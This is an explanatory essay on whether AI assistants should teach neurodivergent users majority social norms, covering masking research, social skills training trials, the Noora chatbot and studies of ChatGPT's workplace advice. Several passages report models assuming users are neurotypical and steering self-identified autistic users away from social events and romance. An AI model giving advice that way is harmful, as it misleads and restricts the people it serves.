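# Whose social norms should AI assistants coach neurodivergent users toward?

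## Masking, social norms and the advice people ask assistants for

Suppose a manager tells an autistic employee, or one with ADHD, that she comes across as arrogant and abrasive. She describes the complaint to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and asks what she should change. The assistant can teach her how most of her colleagues would have put things. It can also decline to treat her manner as a fault, explain each side to the other, or ask what she wants. Researchers, designers and neurodivergent people disagree about which of these would help her, and much of the disagreement is about whose social norms should be the standard.

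Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from most people's, and everyone else is neurotypical. A person's neurotype is the broad kind of mind they have, such as autistic, ADHD or neurotypical. The polling company YouGov points out that no official list settles which conditions count as neurodivergent, which may be partly why estimates vary a good deal. YouGov found that 19% of Americans identify as neurodivergent, while the nonprofit Understood.org and The Harris Poll estimated 31% of US adults in their *2026 Neurodiversity at Work Survey*.

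### Autism and ADHD in social life

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects how a person communicates, thinks, senses and behaves with others. According to research brought together in *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Wigdor and colleagues, 2025), autistic people tend to prefer directness, take words literally and make little use of social cues in conversation. Neurotypical people often hint instead of making requests, and use small talk for contact rather than information. A manager who says "you might want to look at those figures again" usually means it as an instruction, but an autistic employee may hear a suggestion and leave the figures alone. When she says "these figures are wrong" to pass on information, the manager may hear an attack. Repeated misunderstandings like these can lead to autistic people losing friendships, missing promotions and going without decent health care.

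ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) causes social difficulties in a different way, by affecting attention, impulse control and time management. People with ADHD may know they should wait their turn to speak but interrupt because they will otherwise forget the thought. They may lose track of a friend's story or arrive late to a meeting they care about. Other people can easily mistake this for disregard. Many people with ADHD also describe intense distress at criticism or exclusion, which they often call rejection-sensitive dysphoria. It is not a formal diagnosis, but it affects how they might feel about a remark like the manager's. Some people have both conditions and the difficulties that come with each.

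A diagnosis predicts much less about an individual than these sketches suggest. Some autistic people do not speak and others lecture for a living, and some are diagnosed at two and others in their sixties. Research on assistants covers only part of this range. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, caution that the autistic people whose posts they studied were probably verbally fluent and comfortable with technology, and that non-speaking people and those with higher support needs are largely missing. Advice that suits autistic users in general may therefore be a poor fit for the person asking.

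### Norms and masking

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow largely because they expect it of one another. Breaking one brings disapproval, which can range from a raised eyebrow to being fired. Most norms are unwritten, which makes them difficult for someone who takes language literally. Norms also differ in their purpose. Some protect people, such as the norm against humiliating a colleague in front of others, while others, such as asking about a colleague's weekend before asking for a report, are mostly one way of being friendly among many.

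Masking, which many researchers call camouflaging, means hiding or compensating for neurodivergent traits to pass or fit in. An autistic person might force herself to make eye contact, or fake it by looking at the tip of the other person's nose. Hull, Mandy and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the camouflaging autistic traits questionnaire short form (CATQ-SF)*, describe masking as sometimes a practised skill and sometimes an automatic response to stigma. They also relate it to impression management, which everybody does when they watch and adjust how they come across. They say autistic masking may still be distinctive in its motives, mental effort and consequences, but that researchers have yet to establish where the overlap ends.

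Researchers usually measure masking with the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q). In *Development and Validation of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q)*, Hull, Mandy and colleagues (2018) wrote 48 trial statements, drawing mainly on autistic adults' descriptions of their own habits, and gave them to 354 autistic and 478 non-autistic people. They had expected the answers to fall into two groups, compensation and masking, but the statistical analysis showed a third, which they named assimilation. The final version has 25 statements, each with seven answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five of them, such as "I feel free to be myself when I am with other people", are scored in reverse. Totals range from 25 to 175, and a higher total means more masking.

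The table shows the average answer per statement, on a scale of 1 to 7, for 200 autistic and 202 non-autistic people. They were in the half of the sample that Hull and colleagues used to derive the three parts.

| Part of the CAT-Q | What it covers | Everyday example | Autistic | Non-autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation (9 statements) | Ways around social difficulties | Preparing a list of questions before a work lunch | 4.42 | 2.89 |
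| Masking (8 statements) | Hiding autistic traits or putting on a non-autistic front | Arranging one's face to look interested while a colleague talks | 4.55 | 4.29 |
| Assimilation (8 statements) | Forcing oneself through social situations and feeling unable to be oneself in them | Staying at a leaving party while feeling like an actor in a part | 5.29 | 3.32 |
| Whole questionnaire | | | 4.79 | 3.48 |

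The autistic group averages about 120 points in total, and the non-autistic group about 87. "Masking" names both the whole phenomenon and one of its parts, and the two groups barely differ on that part, which includes managing one's facial expressions. They differ widely on assimilation, the sense of performing around other people. The groups' scores also overlap. Given the spread that Hull and colleagues report, and assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen non-autistic person would outscore a randomly chosen autistic person nearly one time in five.

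Critics doubt that the questionnaire measures only masking. It also focuses on autistic traits, so it is a poor guide to how hard someone with ADHD works to avoid interrupting.

### Deficit or difference

People's views of masking depend partly on what they think autism and ADHD are. On the deficit view, or medical model, they are disorders in the person, and treatment or training should reduce the impairments they bring. On the difference view, they are natural variations in the human mind, and much of the hardship comes from barriers such as job interviews, open-plan offices and rules of conversation that suit other kinds of people. The neurodiversity movement has argued for the difference view since the 1990s. In a 2023 study by Guberman and colleagues, autistic people on Twitter mostly described autism this way, while researchers often kept to the medical model. Technology has tended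 to reflect the medical model too. *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of wearable devices for autism in which only 10% met needs that autistic people had expressed, such as help with sensory overload; the other 90% aimed to make behaviour look more neurotypical. A person can combine the two views, believing that autism brings real impairments and that other people make them worse. But the views affect how to answer the employee's question, because the deficit view implies that she lacks a skill, while the difference view allows that her colleagues may be the ones who lack it.

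### What people ask assistants

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, searched 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit for posts about ChatGPT, chatbots and AI from November 2022 to January 2024. Only autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia had enough material to study, which left 27 communities and about 55,000 posts, comments and replies. Three researchers coded 1,653 of these by hand and found 20 kinds of use, which they grouped under emotional well-being, mental health support, interpersonal communication, learning, and professional development and productivity.

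Among autistic posters, interpersonal communication was the largest category, at 35% of entries. Within it, 40% of uses concerned conveying tone and intention, and 37% concerned working out what other people had meant. The rest were split equally between rehearsing difficult conversations and what the researchers call translation between neurotypical and neurodivergent people. Posters with ADHD wrote mostly about productivity (26%) and much less about communication (7%). Of their communication uses, 95% concerned tone, but that figure is based on only 20 to 30 entries, so it is only a rough indication.

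Carik and colleagues paraphrased the posts to protect the writers. One autistic person finds professional emails extremely hard because they follow norms that neurotypical people seem to just know, and uses ChatGPT to supply those norms. Another had been told that even his emails have a "cold face" and wanted a prompt that would make them warmer. Someone with ADHD runs replies to friends through ChatGPT during heavy discussions to avoid being misunderstood, and another vents to it when rejection-sensitive dysphoria takes over. An autistic poster who had been bullied used it to understand why people bully. Nearly all of these uses leave the neurodivergent person to do the adjusting, by softening their own messages or working out what other people mean.

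About 8% of the autism entries were complaints. The most common, making up 43% of them, was that the text no longer sounded like its author. Another 17% were about neurotypical bias in the answers. One person with ADHD reasoned that a model trained on the internet will reflect the majority's perspective. The posts all date from ChatGPT's first fourteen months, and today's models are very different, so the study is better evidence of what people want from an assistant than of what they now get.

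Ma and colleagues studied 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, dating up to September 2025, that mention both ChatGPT and autism. Translation between autistic and neurotypical ways of talking was again the most prominent benefit. It accounted for 36% of the labels that the researchers attached to helpful uses, ahead of getting tasks started and organised at 24%. One user drafted an angry message to a colleague, saying he had contacted him three times in the past week and received only something vague about "later". ChatGPT removed the anger but kept the demand, in a calm note saying that the writer's own part of the system was working and that the colleague would need to take the lead. Another user, after many such successes, could no longer send an email without running it through ChatGPT first, and called the result the "ultimate masking".

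The Harris Poll conducted the *2026 Neurodiversity at Work Survey* for Understood.org in March 2026, questioning 2,073 US adults, of whom 614 identified as neurodivergent. Among neurodivergent employees, 78% used AI tools, compared with 59% of neurotypical employees. The survey covers AI use in general, so it doesn't show how many wanted social advice. But 72% of neurodivergent employees felt pressure to mask at work, and 70% worried that telling others about their neurodivergence would count against them. This may be why some would turn to AI for social advice, since an employee who is afraid to tell her manager that she is autistic can hardly ask him to explain his hints.

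An assistant is also easier to ask than a person. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* reports that Andrew Begel's laboratory recruited 11 autistic people to try workplace advice from a chatbot and one other source. According to Carik and colleagues, the participants preferred the model's answers to a human's because it did not judge them and was available immediately. *How AI is transforming the lives of neurodivergent people*, from the broadcaster KSL, describes a woman who learned that a reply she thought was straightforward had come across as blunt, even rude. She now regularly has ChatGPT check her tone, and once uploaded months of messages with her best friend to find out what she had missed.

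Neurotypical people ask for this kind of help as well. In 2026, Anthropic analysed a million conversations with its assistant Claude and found that about 6% sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*. Of those, 26% were about work and careers and 12% were about relationships. The figures do not separate users by neurotype.

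### Four views of the assistant's job

Some people think the assistant should teach the employee the majority's norms, because her colleagues and her next employer will judge her by those norms, whatever anyone thinks of them. Opponents want an end to such conformity coaching, meaning advice to behave as neurotypical people do in order to be accepted, at least when the traits it hides are harmless. Others would have the assistant explain each side to the other, so that the manager learns to take her directness at face value and she learns to understand his hints. Still others would have the assistant ask the employee whether she wants to blend in, make herself understood or push back, and then help her do that.

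People who hold these views disagree about facts as well as values. If autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which researchers call the double empathy problem, then coaching only one side solves only part of the problem. If masking damages mental health, every lesson in it does harm that the employee may not foresee when she asks, but if it does little harm, the case for refusing her looks weak. What assistants actually advise matters especially to those who would let the user choose, since the choice means little if the model applies majority norms to every draft without being asked. It also matters which norms are only custom. The employee may owe nobody small talk, but a colleague she has humiliated in a meeting has a real complaint, whatever the employee's neurotype.

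## The case for teaching the majority's norms

The argument for teaching starts with the harm that misunderstandings do to the neurodivergent person. If the employee's manager hears arrogance in a plain statement, her appraisal will reflect it, even if he is wrong and perhaps the one who ought to change. Acquaintances rely on similar impressions when they decide whether to invite someone again, and a police officer may decide that a person who won't meet his eye is hiding something. Supporters of teaching can grant that the other side is at fault in all these cases and still argue that an assistant should explain the rules. If it keeps quiet out of respect for the employee's way of talking, her colleagues will still judge her by rules that nobody has told her.

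On this view, the assistant should answer her question directly. It might explain that many people take a correction better as a question, and suggest "I think the total in row 14 is off, could you check it?" instead of "these figures are wrong". It might add that correcting someone in front of a client usually causes more offence than emailing them afterwards. She can then follow the advice or decide that being blunt is worth the trouble this time, a choice she couldn't make without knowing the norm.

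People who run training programmes tend to justify them by what their clients want. Elizabeth Laugeson founded PEERS, a social skills programme at the University of California, Los Angeles. In Disabled World's *PEERS Social Skills Help Kids with Autism* (2016), she says that most young autistic adults want friends and even romantic relationships but don't know how to form them. *Behavioral Skills Training on Conversational Skills of Students with Autism* (2023) makes a similar case about work, citing earlier research in which autistic students needed direct instruction and sustained support to learn a workplace's social norms and to accept feedback from supervisors.

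### Jobs and unwritten rules

Estimates of how many autistic adults lack work differ widely, partly because they count different things. The Kessler Foundation, a US charity that researches disability, mentions studies in which nearly two in three were out of work, and names communication style as one major reason. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, cite 85 to 90%, but that includes underemployment (work that is below a person's skills or offers too few hours).

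Many of those who are hired don't stay. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which close to a third of 315 autistic adults said an employer had dismissed them. In another study, fewer than a quarter of autistic adults without intellectual disability stayed in competitive employment or education throughout the twelve years they were followed. These figures don't show how many people lost work over their tone, since people also lose jobs because of noise, poor instructions and prejudice.

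Curry and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, gives a better idea of how unwritten rules harm workers. They interviewed 11 people, mostly parents but also job coaches and other professionals, who support workers with autism or with intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). One worker copied the language of the truck drivers around him and was reprimanded. Another repeated a joke because people had laughed the first time. A third asked about bereavement leave to visit a dying relative, then came to work because the relative was still alive. Management thought the request was dishonest and fired him. A job coach described a man whose supervisor liked his work but who was still put on a performance improvement plan, partly because of friction with someone else. The man found that he could manage the technical side of the job or the social side, but not both at once.

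Curry and colleagues conclude that workers are usually told what is expected of them only after they have acted on a guess. Feedback often comes late or is softened. The same job coach said that a warning could sound like "a nice-to-have" when the worker's job depended on heeding it. A sentence of explanation beforehand might have saved the man who asked about bereavement leave, and an assistant can give one at any hour.

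The interviews are limited evidence for teaching the majority's norms. The stories come from the workers' supporters, such as parents and job coaches, rather than the workers themselves, and people tend to call in supporters when something has gone wrong. Curry and colleagues also draw a different lesson from the interviews, that employers should state their expectations before penalising anyone for missing them. Advocates of teaching can agree with this. Employers may be legally required to make such changes, but employees still have to get through appraisals before the changes are made.

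Autistic workers themselves describe the same trouble. All 11 participants in Jang and colleagues' study had struggled with vague instructions, and with colleagues who thought less of them for asking for clarification. Eight complained of unwritten rules, many of which they had learned by breaking them. One woman who had worked for 28 years said the fault always seemed to be hers, because "the common denominator is me". Five said they had nobody to rely on for advice about communication at work.

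### How social skills training works

Social skills training is structured teaching of conversation, friendship and workplace behaviour, usually based on how neurotypical people behave. Its five usual steps are instruction, modelling, role-play, feedback and homework, according to *Embodied conversational agents for multimodal automated social skills training* (Tanaka, Negoro and colleagues, 2017).

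PEERS, the Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills, is among the most widely tested social skills programmes. It began with teenagers, and researchers first showed in 2009 that it could work for them, according to *Adapting the PEERS® for Young Adults Program for Autistic Adults*. A version for young adults followed in 2012. *Variables Associated With Successful Treatment Outcomes of Autistic Youth Enrolled in PEERS* describes the teenage programme as 14 sessions of 90 minutes on topics such as electronic communication, handling teasing or bullying, and having friends over. Parents learn the same material so that they can coach between sessions.

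In a session on get-togethers, the programme's term for meeting up with friends, the trainer might start by explaining the rules, for instance that the host should let the guest help choose what to do. She then asks why a guest might mind if the host spent the afternoon playing a game alone, so that the group works out the reason for the rule instead of just memorising it. She acts out good hosting, the members practise it with each other, and she tells each of them what worked and what to change. For homework, they invite somebody over, and a parent helps plan the visit.

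Teaching the majority's norms means putting into words what most people pick up by watching. An assistant can do much of this by explaining a rule, giving an example and rehearsing a difficult conversation. An assistant that only rewrites emails provides the example but not the practice. The user Ma and colleagues describe, who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT, had received a lot of this kind of help and had perhaps learned very little from it.

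The rules are also local. In *Cultural Adaptation and Evaluation of the PEERS® Program for Autistic Young Adults*, Motamed, Jamaloo and colleagues (2026) report that they had to adapt PEERS to the local culture when they took it to Iran. This suggests that much of what the programme teaches is custom rather than a universal standard of good behaviour. Supporters can accept this, because people need to know the customs of the place where they live and work, however arbitrary those customs are.

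### What the trials found

Training in the majority's social norms reliably teaches people the rules. The evidence that it helps them make friends is weaker, and there is very little evidence about its effect on employment.

In the latest meta-analysis of PEERS, Cheng and Shi (2025) pooled 21 randomised and 10 non-randomised trials and found a significant gain on a test of social knowledge. Participants also became better at applying the skills, but caregivers' and teachers' ratings differed significantly. This difference is a reason for caution, because caregivers often take part in the programme and so are not independent raters. An earlier meta-analysis by Zheng (2021) combined nine studies and found moderate to large effects overall, with the largest on knowledge and the smallest on how often participants got together with friends.

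People can know a social rule and still struggle to use it in a fast conversation. *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone* describes training as a good source of scripts for tasks such as declining a request, but adds that people sometimes struggle to transfer them to real life. *Investigating a caregiver-assisted social skills group programme* reports a similar gap in a trial outside autism, which gave PEERS to teenagers with brain injuries or cerebral palsy. The trained group scored 6.8 points higher than the control group on social knowledge, and still led after 26 weeks, but the two groups did not differ on the trial's main measure of social skills. Parents reported about four times as many invited get-togethers in the trained group, but the uncertainty around that estimate ranged from no difference to a sixteenfold one.

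The more encouraging results on friendship come from two early trials of the young adult version, each with 12 people in training and 10 on a waiting list. According to *Psychosocial therapeutic approaches for high-functioning autistic adults*, trained participants' social skills and knowledge improved in both. In the first, they also met up with others more often and felt less lonely. With groups this small, a couple of people having a good or bad few months can shift the average.

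Larger reviews mostly rely on what parents report. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Social Skills Training for Adults* (2021) pooled five randomised trials with 145 autistic adults and found a large improvement in social responsiveness, as rated by their parents. None of the trials compared training with another group activity, so some of the gain may have come from spending time each week with friendly people. The results are weaker in children. *Effectiveness of Social Skills Training Interventions for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Alahmari and Alhabbad, 2025) combined four studies and found a small to moderate effect on social responsiveness that could have been due to chance. A 2026 review, *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth*, reports large gains from PEERS among teenagers but warns that most studies of interventions for school-age autistic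 children have design flaws. In many, the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the training.

None of these pooled results measures whether people get or keep jobs, even though the argument for teaching relies heavily on employment. Findings on wellbeing conflict. *Bridging research and practice* cites studies in which anxiety fell after training, but also warnings from other studies that training can worsen anxiety and distress, depending on the person's mental health. The possible harm from masking learned in training is a further question. The factors that predict who will benefit are also still largely unknown, according to *In-person UCLA-PEERS® program for adolescents with autism spectrum disorder in Italy*.

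Almost all of these trials enrolled autistic people, and the case for teaching looks different for ADHD. A lesson on taking turns adds little for someone who interrupts despite knowing the rule, and a reminder just before a meeting would probably help more. The people Curry and colleagues interviewed designed similar tools for the workers they support, including a quiet audio cue for when a chat with a customer runs too long.

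### Noora, an AI coach

The most direct test of an AI system as a teacher of social norms is a Stanford University study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues built a chatbot called Noora on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to teach people how to reply when someone shares good or bad news. Noora presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful". The user marks it as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. The model grades the reply and explains the grade. Noora shows confetti for correct answers, and if the reply falls short, it shows a better one that the researchers wrote in advance.

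The trial had 30 participants aged 11 to 35, all formally diagnosed with autism and able to hold a 20-minute conversation. Half used Noora for about four weeks, with a target of ten statements a day, five days a week, while the other half waited. Before and after this period, each participant had a video call of about 20 minutes with a professional experienced in working with autistic people, who mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news. An empathetic reply had to be relevant and show understanding, or offer comfort or support. When the professional said she'd had the worst day, "Bummer" and "I'm so sorry to hear that. What's going on?" both counted as empathetic, but "Uh huh" and "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" did not.

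In these calls, the Noora group's share of empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51%, while the waiting group's went from 29% to 31%. The effect size was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Koegel and colleagues call medium to large. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen Noora user would have improved more than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 84% of the time. So the gain carried over from the app to conversation with a human, which earlier technology of this kind had often failed to show.

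There are several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Because of a technical fault, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some of the wrong material, and the researchers replaced them with ten others, which weakens the randomisation. The Noora group also started with lower scores, so it had more room to improve. Some calls had as few as five openings, so a single reply could change someone's score by 20 points. About a third of the participants improved only slightly. A video call with a professional who provides openings is also an easier setting than lunch with a group of colleagues.

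Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes a second study, in which three autistic hospital interns, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts. Job coaches mentioned a mistake at work or said they felt overwhelmed, then noted the intern's reply. One intern went from about 50% empathetic replies to between 75% and 100%, and the other two also improved. The researchers staggered the starting dates, so a single event at the hospital is unlikely to explain all three gains. But a study of three people can't show how the method would work for autistic employees in general.

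Research on AI coaching is still thin. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only ten eligible studies in five databases searched up to February 2025, including the Noora trial. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) covers ADHD, dyslexia and cognitive impairment as well as autism, and found 24 randomised trials of AI interventions. It concludes that generative AI can improve language and communication skills, but that the trials differ too much in design and participants to support general claims.

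### Advice from a general chatbot

Noora's designers wrote or checked every opening statement and model answer, but a general assistant has no such script. An early study by Jang and colleagues, from Andrew Begel's laboratory, looked at what happens when autistic workers ask a general assistant for advice. The 11 participants put questions from their own working lives to what they believed were two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper. Paprika ran on GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student with three years' work experience who had consulted a specialist and typed the answers.

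Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. They rated its helpfulness at 5.75 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 for the student, and felt it understood them better. The preference held after the researchers slowed GPT-4 down and kept its answers to about the student's length. Participants liked the numbered steps, the privacy and the friendly tone. One called it "awfully earnest", which she didn't often get from people. Jang and colleagues point out that most of these qualities have little to do with whether the advice is good.

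A counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students read the transcripts and was much less impressed. She would have given some of the same advice, such as keeping written records during a conflict with a supervisor. But GPT-4 also told people to "be approachable", which to most neurotypical people means making eye contact and laughing at jokes. An autistic person might find these hard, or might not know that the phrase implies them. GPT-4 told a veterinary assistant always to put the patient's satisfaction first, which served her employer better than it served her. It also tended to assume that difficult conversations would go well, so the user had no plan if a supervisor refused.

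The counsellor also disliked GPT-4's advice to embrace one's unique qualities, because many of her clients had found that being themselves at work caused problems. So she faulted the model for assuming that the user was neurotypical and for offering reassurance too easily. Someone who favours teaching the majority's norms would say that GPT-4 could fix both faults by stating the actual rule and what tends to happen to people who break it. But this was one specialist's opinion of one 2023 model, and only two participants had told the model that they were autistic. When they did, it gave neurotypical advice less often but didn't stop.

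A later paper, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), found a different problem in 345,000 answers from six models, all well behind today's best. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found this supportive, while others found it infantilising. If assistants should teach the majority's norms, this advice is a serious failure, because someone who skips the office drinks on an assistant's advice doesn't learn how to handle them.

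According to Carnegie Mellon University, Begel thinks a chatbot trained specifically for autistic people's problems might avoid giving bad advice. He added that not everyone in the autism community would welcome it.

### Resemblance as the measure of success

The main objection to this research is that it often counts resembling neurotypical people as improvement. Tanaka and colleagues' automated trainer, for example, filmed users telling a story and measured how much they smiled, how fast and loudly they spoke and how long their words were. It then plotted the results against those of model speakers and instructed users to emulate the models in every respect. Someone who told a funny story with a straight face could lose marks for it even if the listener laughed a lot.

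Noora's standard is looser, but the objection still partly applies. *Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, criticises the project for taking empathy to mean a specific set of neurotypical conversational signals and for training only one side of the conversation. Some of Koegel and colleagues' own data fit that criticism. Participants correctly judged whether a statement was good or bad news 93% of the time, so at least in writing they mostly recognised the feeling but lacked the expected words. Noora also rejected the reply "Sorry to hear that. Me too", on the grounds that it shifted attention to the speaker, though the human raters accepted it. Many people, autistic or not, show sympathy by mentioning a similar trouble of their own.

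Koegel and colleagues respond that the participants chose this goal. Of the 53 people they approached or screened, 51 said they wanted to improve their social lives, and the trial took only those who had marked difficulty with this kind of reply. Noora accepted many different answers as correct. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 users said they would recommend it, and 11 said they regularly used what they had learned. Training can also have aims that have little to do with resembling the majority. *Fit-for-purpose Psychological Interventions to Support the Well-Being of Autistic Adults* describes social skills training as contentious when it assumes one correct way to interact, but also as a recommended approach in the UK for building self-advocacy and practical skills, such as making phone calls or asking for help.

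The reply answers fairly well, at least for adults, the charge that researchers are imposing neurotypical manners on people who don't want them. It does less to defend the measure. Koegel and colleagues scored what participants said but did not report whether it made the person on the other end of the call feel any better. They also leave effects on employment and relationships to future research. For the employee whose manager complained about her tone, the most important results are whether the complaints stop and whether, a year later, she is still in the job and glad she took the advice.

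## The case against coaching people to hide their traits

Even if the employee takes the advice, the complaints stop and she keeps her job, opponents of conformity coaching would ask how the effort of conforming affected her. Sinclair (2010), a founder of the neurodiversity movement, writes in *Being Autistic Together* that autistic adults who manage to engage with other people may come away drained, and possibly even damaged, by what they had to do to "succeed". Opponents also think that the majority demands conformity largely for its own comfort, and that lessons in passing as neurotypical teach people that something is wrong with them.

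### The neurodiversity movement's argument

Jim Sinclair, who co-founded the autistic-run organisation Autism Network International in 1992, told parents at a Toronto conference a year later to stop grieving for the normal child they had expected. *Don't Mourn for Us* (Sinclair, 1993) describes autism as a way of being that colours every thought and perception, with no normal child hidden behind it. If this is right, an autistic person who learns to look neurotypical is as autistic as before, and now has the extra work of looking neurotypical. Sinclair compares a parent and an autistic child to two people without a common language, and asks parents to do some of the translating, since autistic people who manage to function in society at all have been doing it all their lives.

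Nick Walker, an autistic scholar, developed the theory behind this. In *Throw Away the Master's Tools*, Walker (2012) calls the deficit view the pathology paradigm because it assumes there is one right way for a mind to work. In the neurodiversity paradigm, her version of the difference view, neurotypical people are more numerous but no more correct, much as the Han Chinese are the world's largest ethnic group but not the default human beings. Walker thinks the pathology paradigm explains why people blame autistic people's poor empathy and communication both when an autistic person misunderstands a neurotypical person and when a neurotypical person misunderstands an autistic one.

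She considers advice to conform part of the pathology paradigm, even when it comes from a successful autistic person telling others to try harder. People who hear such messages all their lives come to repeat them to themselves, which she calls internalised oppression. The employee might take one tip about her tone as useful information, but after two years of corrections she might well conclude that the way she naturally writes is wrong.

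The case against coaching someone to hide a trait only requires that the trait be harmless, like a flat voice or looking away while listening. It doesn't depend on the whole comparison between autism and ethnicity, which many people reject because autism can bring difficulties that would remain in a welcoming society. Sinclair mentions some, such as not noticing hunger, or a home becoming chaotic without someone to give reminders.

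The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), a US organisation run by autistic people, has turned this argument into rules for therapists and teachers. ASAN argues in *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) that a service should not try to change a trait just because it is autistic or makes someone look different. If harsh classroom lights give a pupil meltdowns, the school should change the lights instead of training him to bear them. ASAN also rejects teaching autistic children that their neurotypical peers' way of being is the correct one, even if the teacher only implies it by always holding up those peers as the model. An AI assistant can imply the same thing if it softens every blunt draft and never suggests that the reader might take the words at face value.

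### Applied behaviour analysis and social skills training

The movement's fiercest criticism is of applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy, mostly for children, that uses rewards and repetition to change behaviour, for example to increase eye contact or reduce hand-flapping. According to *A Passing Problem*, a paper on research ethics, proponents urge parents to arrange 25 to 40 hours of ABA a week, which leaves a small child little time for anything else.

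The Autistic Self Advocacy Network says applied behaviour analysis (ABA) aims to make autistic children look and act non-autistic, and condemns brutal methods that it says some practitioners still use. *Autism & the Pathology Paradigm* (Walker, 2016) argues that behaviourists misrepresent outward compliance as recovery and ignore the long-term psychological harm. A boy who has learned to keep his hands still may look calmer to adults but have lost a way of calming himself.

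Defenders of ABA reply that it has become much gentler. ASAN answers that gentler methods don't excuse the same goal. But it doesn't reject every service called ABA, because some largely ethical ones use the name so that insurers will pay for them. It also accepts teaching a child not to run into traffic, even if the child doesn't want to be taught, provided that someone explains why it matters.

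*A Passing Problem* traces much of the trouble to how researchers measure progress. One rating scale covers whether a child flaps his hands or puts unusual stress on words, and Tricare, the US military's health programme, makes ABA providers submit it every six months. The SRS-2, one of the most common measures in autism trials, includes items on unusual eye contact and a voice with less inflection than most people's. Researchers can therefore report an improvement when participants have only become less noticeable. But the SRS-2 also covers whether a child can tell others how he feels and whether he has difficulty making friends, and few people would object to help with either.

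The paper proposes that a treatment should serve a beneficial purpose other than passing, and should be the least burdensome way of achieving it. This test is meant for ethics boards, but it also applies to the employee's question. Keeping colleagues from reading a correction as an accusation is a purpose other than passing. One added line, such as "just flagging this, no criticism meant", might achieve it with much less burden than rewriting every email in someone else's voice.

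Social skills training draws a milder version of the same criticism. ASAN objects to programmes that merely encourage people to "act neurotypical", and to those that crowd out other help. Someone who can't use the bus because of the noise, for example, gains little from lessons in conversation. The young autistic adults in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens* complained of programmes that enforced irrelevant or redundant skills. *A Passing Problem* cites research suggesting that a trained manner can seem inauthentic to others and so make friendships harder. However, young adults in the small PEERS trial met up with others more often after training, which counts somewhat against that claim.

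### What affirming practitioners teach instead

Practitioners who describe their work as neurodiversity-affirming still teach, but according to *Priorities and Perspectives Regarding Goals and Outcomes of Support for Autistic Children*, they judge success by comfort, authenticity and autonomy instead of closeness to neurotypical norms. They also think of independence as having choices, which a person can have while relying on a lot of help. Some of the clinicians in *Redefining autism in adulthood interventions in and through social virtual environments* explained neurotypical norms to clients as information for making their own decisions ("you get to decide how you wanna take it"). Italian clinicians in the same study emphasized decoding social situations and structured practice more.

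Much of the affirming approach concerns self-advocacy, which means working out what you need and asking for it. A person might tell colleagues that she needs a moment before answering, or ask them not to comment on her facial expression. For the employee, an assistant could draft a note to her manager: "I tend to say things plainly and I don't mean them as criticism. If something I write sounds harsh, please tell me which part. When you want me to change something, a direct instruction works best." The note is open about her traits without mentioning a diagnosis.

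Repeatedly stating one's needs also takes effort. *Communication in Autistic Adults* recommends learning self-advocacy but warns that it can lead to fatigue or burnout, so it asks non-autistic people to act as allies. ASAN considers the research behind ABA weak, but says the same of the research behind many alternatives.

### Is masking a free choice?

Pearson and Rose (2021), in *A Conceptual Analysis of Autistic Masking*, doubt that an adult's wish to blend in is as free as it looks, and their subtitle refers to "the illusion of choice". Their doubt counts against a reply that supporters of coaching could make, that none of this matters if an adult wants to blend in.

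The case against coaching autistic people to hide their traits starts with how psychiatry defines autism. People get the diagnosis only if their traits cause significant impairment, so the category presents autistic ways of acting as faults. Most other people seem to share this view. Pearson and Rose cite research in which non-autistic people gave negative ratings to 80% of the traits stereotypically linked with autism.

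Their next premise comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued in 1963 that people with a stigmatised attribute try to conceal it. They watch themselves to keep the attribute secret or, if others already know, to avoid making matters worse. An autistic person therefore faces pressure whether or not she tells anyone.

On this account, masking is the same kind of concealment. In ordinary impression management, people choose which part of themselves to emphasise, whereas an autistic person who masks may be suppressing a part. Pearson and Rose offer this distinction tentatively, since one study could not separate the two in autistic people. Because some masking is automatic, they conclude that it is self-protection and not necessarily a conscious choice.

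They also offer a hypothesis, for other researchers to test, about how masking could lead to burnout. Suppressing one's reactions takes effort and makes it harder to notice rising stress, until the person reaches a breaking point. About half of autistic people already have difficulty identifying their own emotions, which would make burnout more likely.

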